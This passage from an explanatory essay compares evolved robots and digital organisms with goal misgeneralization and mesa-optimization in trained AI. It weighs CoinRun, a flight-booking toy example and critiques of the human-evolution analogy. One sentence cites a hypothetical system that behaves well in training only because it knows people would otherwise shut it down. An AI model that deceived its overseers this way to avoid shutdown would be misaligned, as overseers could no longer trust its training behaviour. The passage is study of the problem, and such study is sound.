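| The Avida step counter, on a longer trail | Yes | Partly | Possibly, turning back at the old distance | Nearest to goal misgeneralization |

The alternating networks resemble a case of goal misgeneralization in that their score was correct and they behaved as intended throughout training, but they learned a shortcut policy rather than a shortcut goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish the two: a system pursues a shortcut goal with skill, while a shortcut policy is just a simpler way of choosing actions, such as doing the opposite of whatever last earned a reward. If the networks had been able to recognise food and had still eaten every other item, shuffling the food would have exposed goal misgeneralization. But they had almost no connections, so a little tuning could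 hardly have enabled them to recognise food.

Ofria's organisms meet more of the conditions for goal misgeneralization. They could replicate slowly, as they did on the test inputs, but they replicated fast elsewhere. Outwardly, this resembles a hypothetical system described by Shah and colleagues, which behaves well during training because it knows that people would otherwise shut it down. However, that system would have to work out what to do in situations it had not yet met. The organisms' ancestors had lived in both settings, and selection had directly favoured slow replication in one and fast replication in the other, so the behaviour was not an unexpected response to a new situation.

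Thompson's circuit also still worked when it was moved to another part of the chip, though it did the intended task slightly worse. It did not do some other task well instead. The population then adapted to the new location in a small fraction of the generations it had first needed, so it had kept most of its capability, as measured by how quickly it could be tuned to do the task again.

Of the evolved cases, the step counter most resembles goal misgeneralization. On a lengthened trail it turned back too soon, much as the CoinRun agents headed for the place where the coin used to be. It was also able to find the end of a trail by stepping past it, as it did on trails with left turns. But it took a wrong turn on a new trail, which shows that its skill was fragile, and the evidence comes from only one organism.

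Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal that fits the training equally well. The first requirement helps explain why skills usually failed in the evolved cases. CoinRun's 100,000 levels varied almost everything except the position of the coin, whereas the ninety-degree turner evolved in a single arena and the step counter on four trails. With so little variety, a change in conditions is likely to break the skills as well.

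### What evolved and trained systems have in common

Evolutionary robotics selects robots by what they do under test conditions, and reinforcement learning likewise scores behaviour under training conditions. In both cases, two systems that behave identically under those conditions receive the same score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this for two goals that have the same best strategies throughout training but differ greatly elsewhere. If a training method may return any capable agent that does best in training, it may return one that follows the wrong goal. The theorem shows that this is possible but does not establish how likely it is.

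Shah and colleagues show with a toy example that goal misgeneralization doesn't require a neural network. An assistant that books flights for Alice scores each flight by weighting its cost, number of stops and night travel, then picks the flight with the highest score. It learns the weights by searching for values that reproduce Alice's past choices. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant settles on 1, −5 and 2. The first three flights below come from their example, and the last two, which are invented, present a new choice.

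| Flight | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: one stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: one stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: non-stop, night, cost 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights pick the first flight in the past choice. In the new choice, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight. The assistant can choose cheap flights, and would do so if someone changed its weights. An evolutionary algorithm could produce the same assistant if it scored sets of weights by how many of Alice's choices they reproduced.

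Varying the conditions helped in both fields. Shuffling the food removed the advantage of alternating, Jakobi's random variation produced controllers that worked on real robots, and moving some of the coins helped the CoinRun agents. A short calculation shows how much variation selection needs when a shortcut has an advantage. Suppose the shortcut scores g points more than the intended behaviour in an ordinary trial and d points less in a trial that exposes it. The intended behaviour scores higher on average if the share of exposing trials is greater than

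g / (g + d).

If a controller scores 100 with a simulator quirk and 20 without it, and a rival always scores 80, the controller leads by 20 with the quirk (g) and trails by 60 without it (d). The rival then has the higher average only if more than a quarter of the trials lack the quirk. In CoinRun, running to the end earned no more than looking for the coin, so g was about zero, and any share of levels with the coin elsewhere should in principle have been enough. The agents still needed some minimum share, probably because running right is easier to learn and a rare loss has little effect on training.

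In both fields, someone also has to think of the right thing to vary. Ellefsen's team had not noticed that the order of the food was regular, and a designer who has only seen coins at the end of a level may not think of moving them. Choosing levels by regret automates part of this work, but only among the levels the program can produce.

### Where the comparison is weak

Most of the evolved controllers probably didn't have goals in any useful sense. The corridor network consisted of 20 numbers that linked sensors to wheels, and Thompson's circuit needed only 32 cells. The definition by Shah and colleagues concerns behaviour, so it doesn't exclude such simple systems. But describing a system as having a goal is useful only if it helps predict what the system will do in new conditions. If a CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the end of the level, we can predict that it will get past unfamiliar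 obstacles to do so. Saying that the turner has the goal of turning ninety degrees adds no predictions beyond those we can already make from its fixed response.

The two kinds of system also learn differently. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the result, then adjusts all the connections together to improve it, whereas an evolutionary search usually changes them at random. Shah and colleagues stress that when several solutions fit the training, the tendencies of the model and the training method largely determine which one appears. Evolution, for example, tends to favour programs that mutations seldom harm. An evolved case can therefore show that a test allows an unwanted solution, but not that gradient descent would find the same one. Even two groups that both used gradient descent to train maze agents got different preferences for colour and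 shape.

Evolved robots are thus good evidence that success in the tested conditions doesn't show how a system will behave elsewhere. CoinRun and the later experiments are much better evidence of goal misgeneralization itself. Researchers could test for it more directly in evolved robots by evolving controllers in hundreds of arenas with different obstacles and a lamp always in the same corner, then moving the lamp. A robot that steered around new obstacles to reach the empty corner would be a clear case.

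### Learned optimization and the argument from human evolution

A separate argument about trained systems uses the evolution of humans, not robots. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is its best-known statement. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because although its designer searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

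Training is itself a search over possible settings of a network. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the network it produces also searches, for example by comparing plans, they call the network a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and the difference shows only when it meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

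Mesa-optimization is a narrower idea than goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues say that their agents could misgeneralize without any internal search, and that their experiments don't demonstrate learned optimization. Designers also face two separate alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what people want, and inner alignment means making a mesa-optimizer's objective match the training objective.

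Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second problem with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it produced brains that can plan. But people use this ability to pursue other goals, and may decide not to have children. The researchers call this an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

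Other writers have relied more heavily on the analogy with evolution, and critics have attacked it on several grounds. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that it pairs the wrong things. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad human-level ability.) People have always designed learning algorithms themselves, and Byrnes expects them to continue doing so. In his version, evolution corresponds to the engineers who write the code, the human genome to the code, learning during a person's life to training, and the adult's thinking to the trained system.

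Quintin Pope makes a related objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Evolution can adjust the genome only once in a generation. If a brain makes two adjustments a second over 20 years, it makes about

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

in the same time. Selection therefore influences a person's goals only indirectly, by shaping how the brain learns, whereas AI training adjusts the network itself. Pope also denies that prehistoric and modern people are like one system in training and then in use. Modern people grow up and learn in the modern world, so they are more like a second training run. In CoinRun, by contrast, the researchers moved the coin after the agent had finished learning, which is what the definition requires.

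*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post, argues that no genome could reliably specify an adult who wants something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment, so evolution's failure to produce such people is weak evidence that training will fail at a different and perhaps easier task. The post also questions whether people have departed from evolution's supposed goal, since most want there to be future people like themselves and the population has grown enormously. One reply objects that people have far fewer children than they could, and adds that whether this counts as misalignment depends on interpretation.

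The post accepts the weaker conclusion that a process that selects for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. Another reply points out that the general argument doesn't need evolution. Optimizing a large system until it scores well doesn't reveal how it gets its score, so nobody can confidently predict what it will do in new conditions without studying it further. The critics' objections don't undermine this argument, but they do count against the stronger claim that AI systems will probably have the wrong goals because people pursue things other than what evolution selected for. On that question, the post argues that experiments on AI systems are now far better evidence than any analogy.

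The objection about learning during life doesn't apply to most evolved robots. The Khepera's genotype set its network's connections directly, so selection acted on the finished controller. Its evolution was therefore more like AI training than human evolution is. But the robot didn't search through plans, so it isn't evidence for the argument about learned optimization. Ellefsen's networks had the two levels that Pope describes, evolution and learning during life, but the alternating networks learned nothing about the food.
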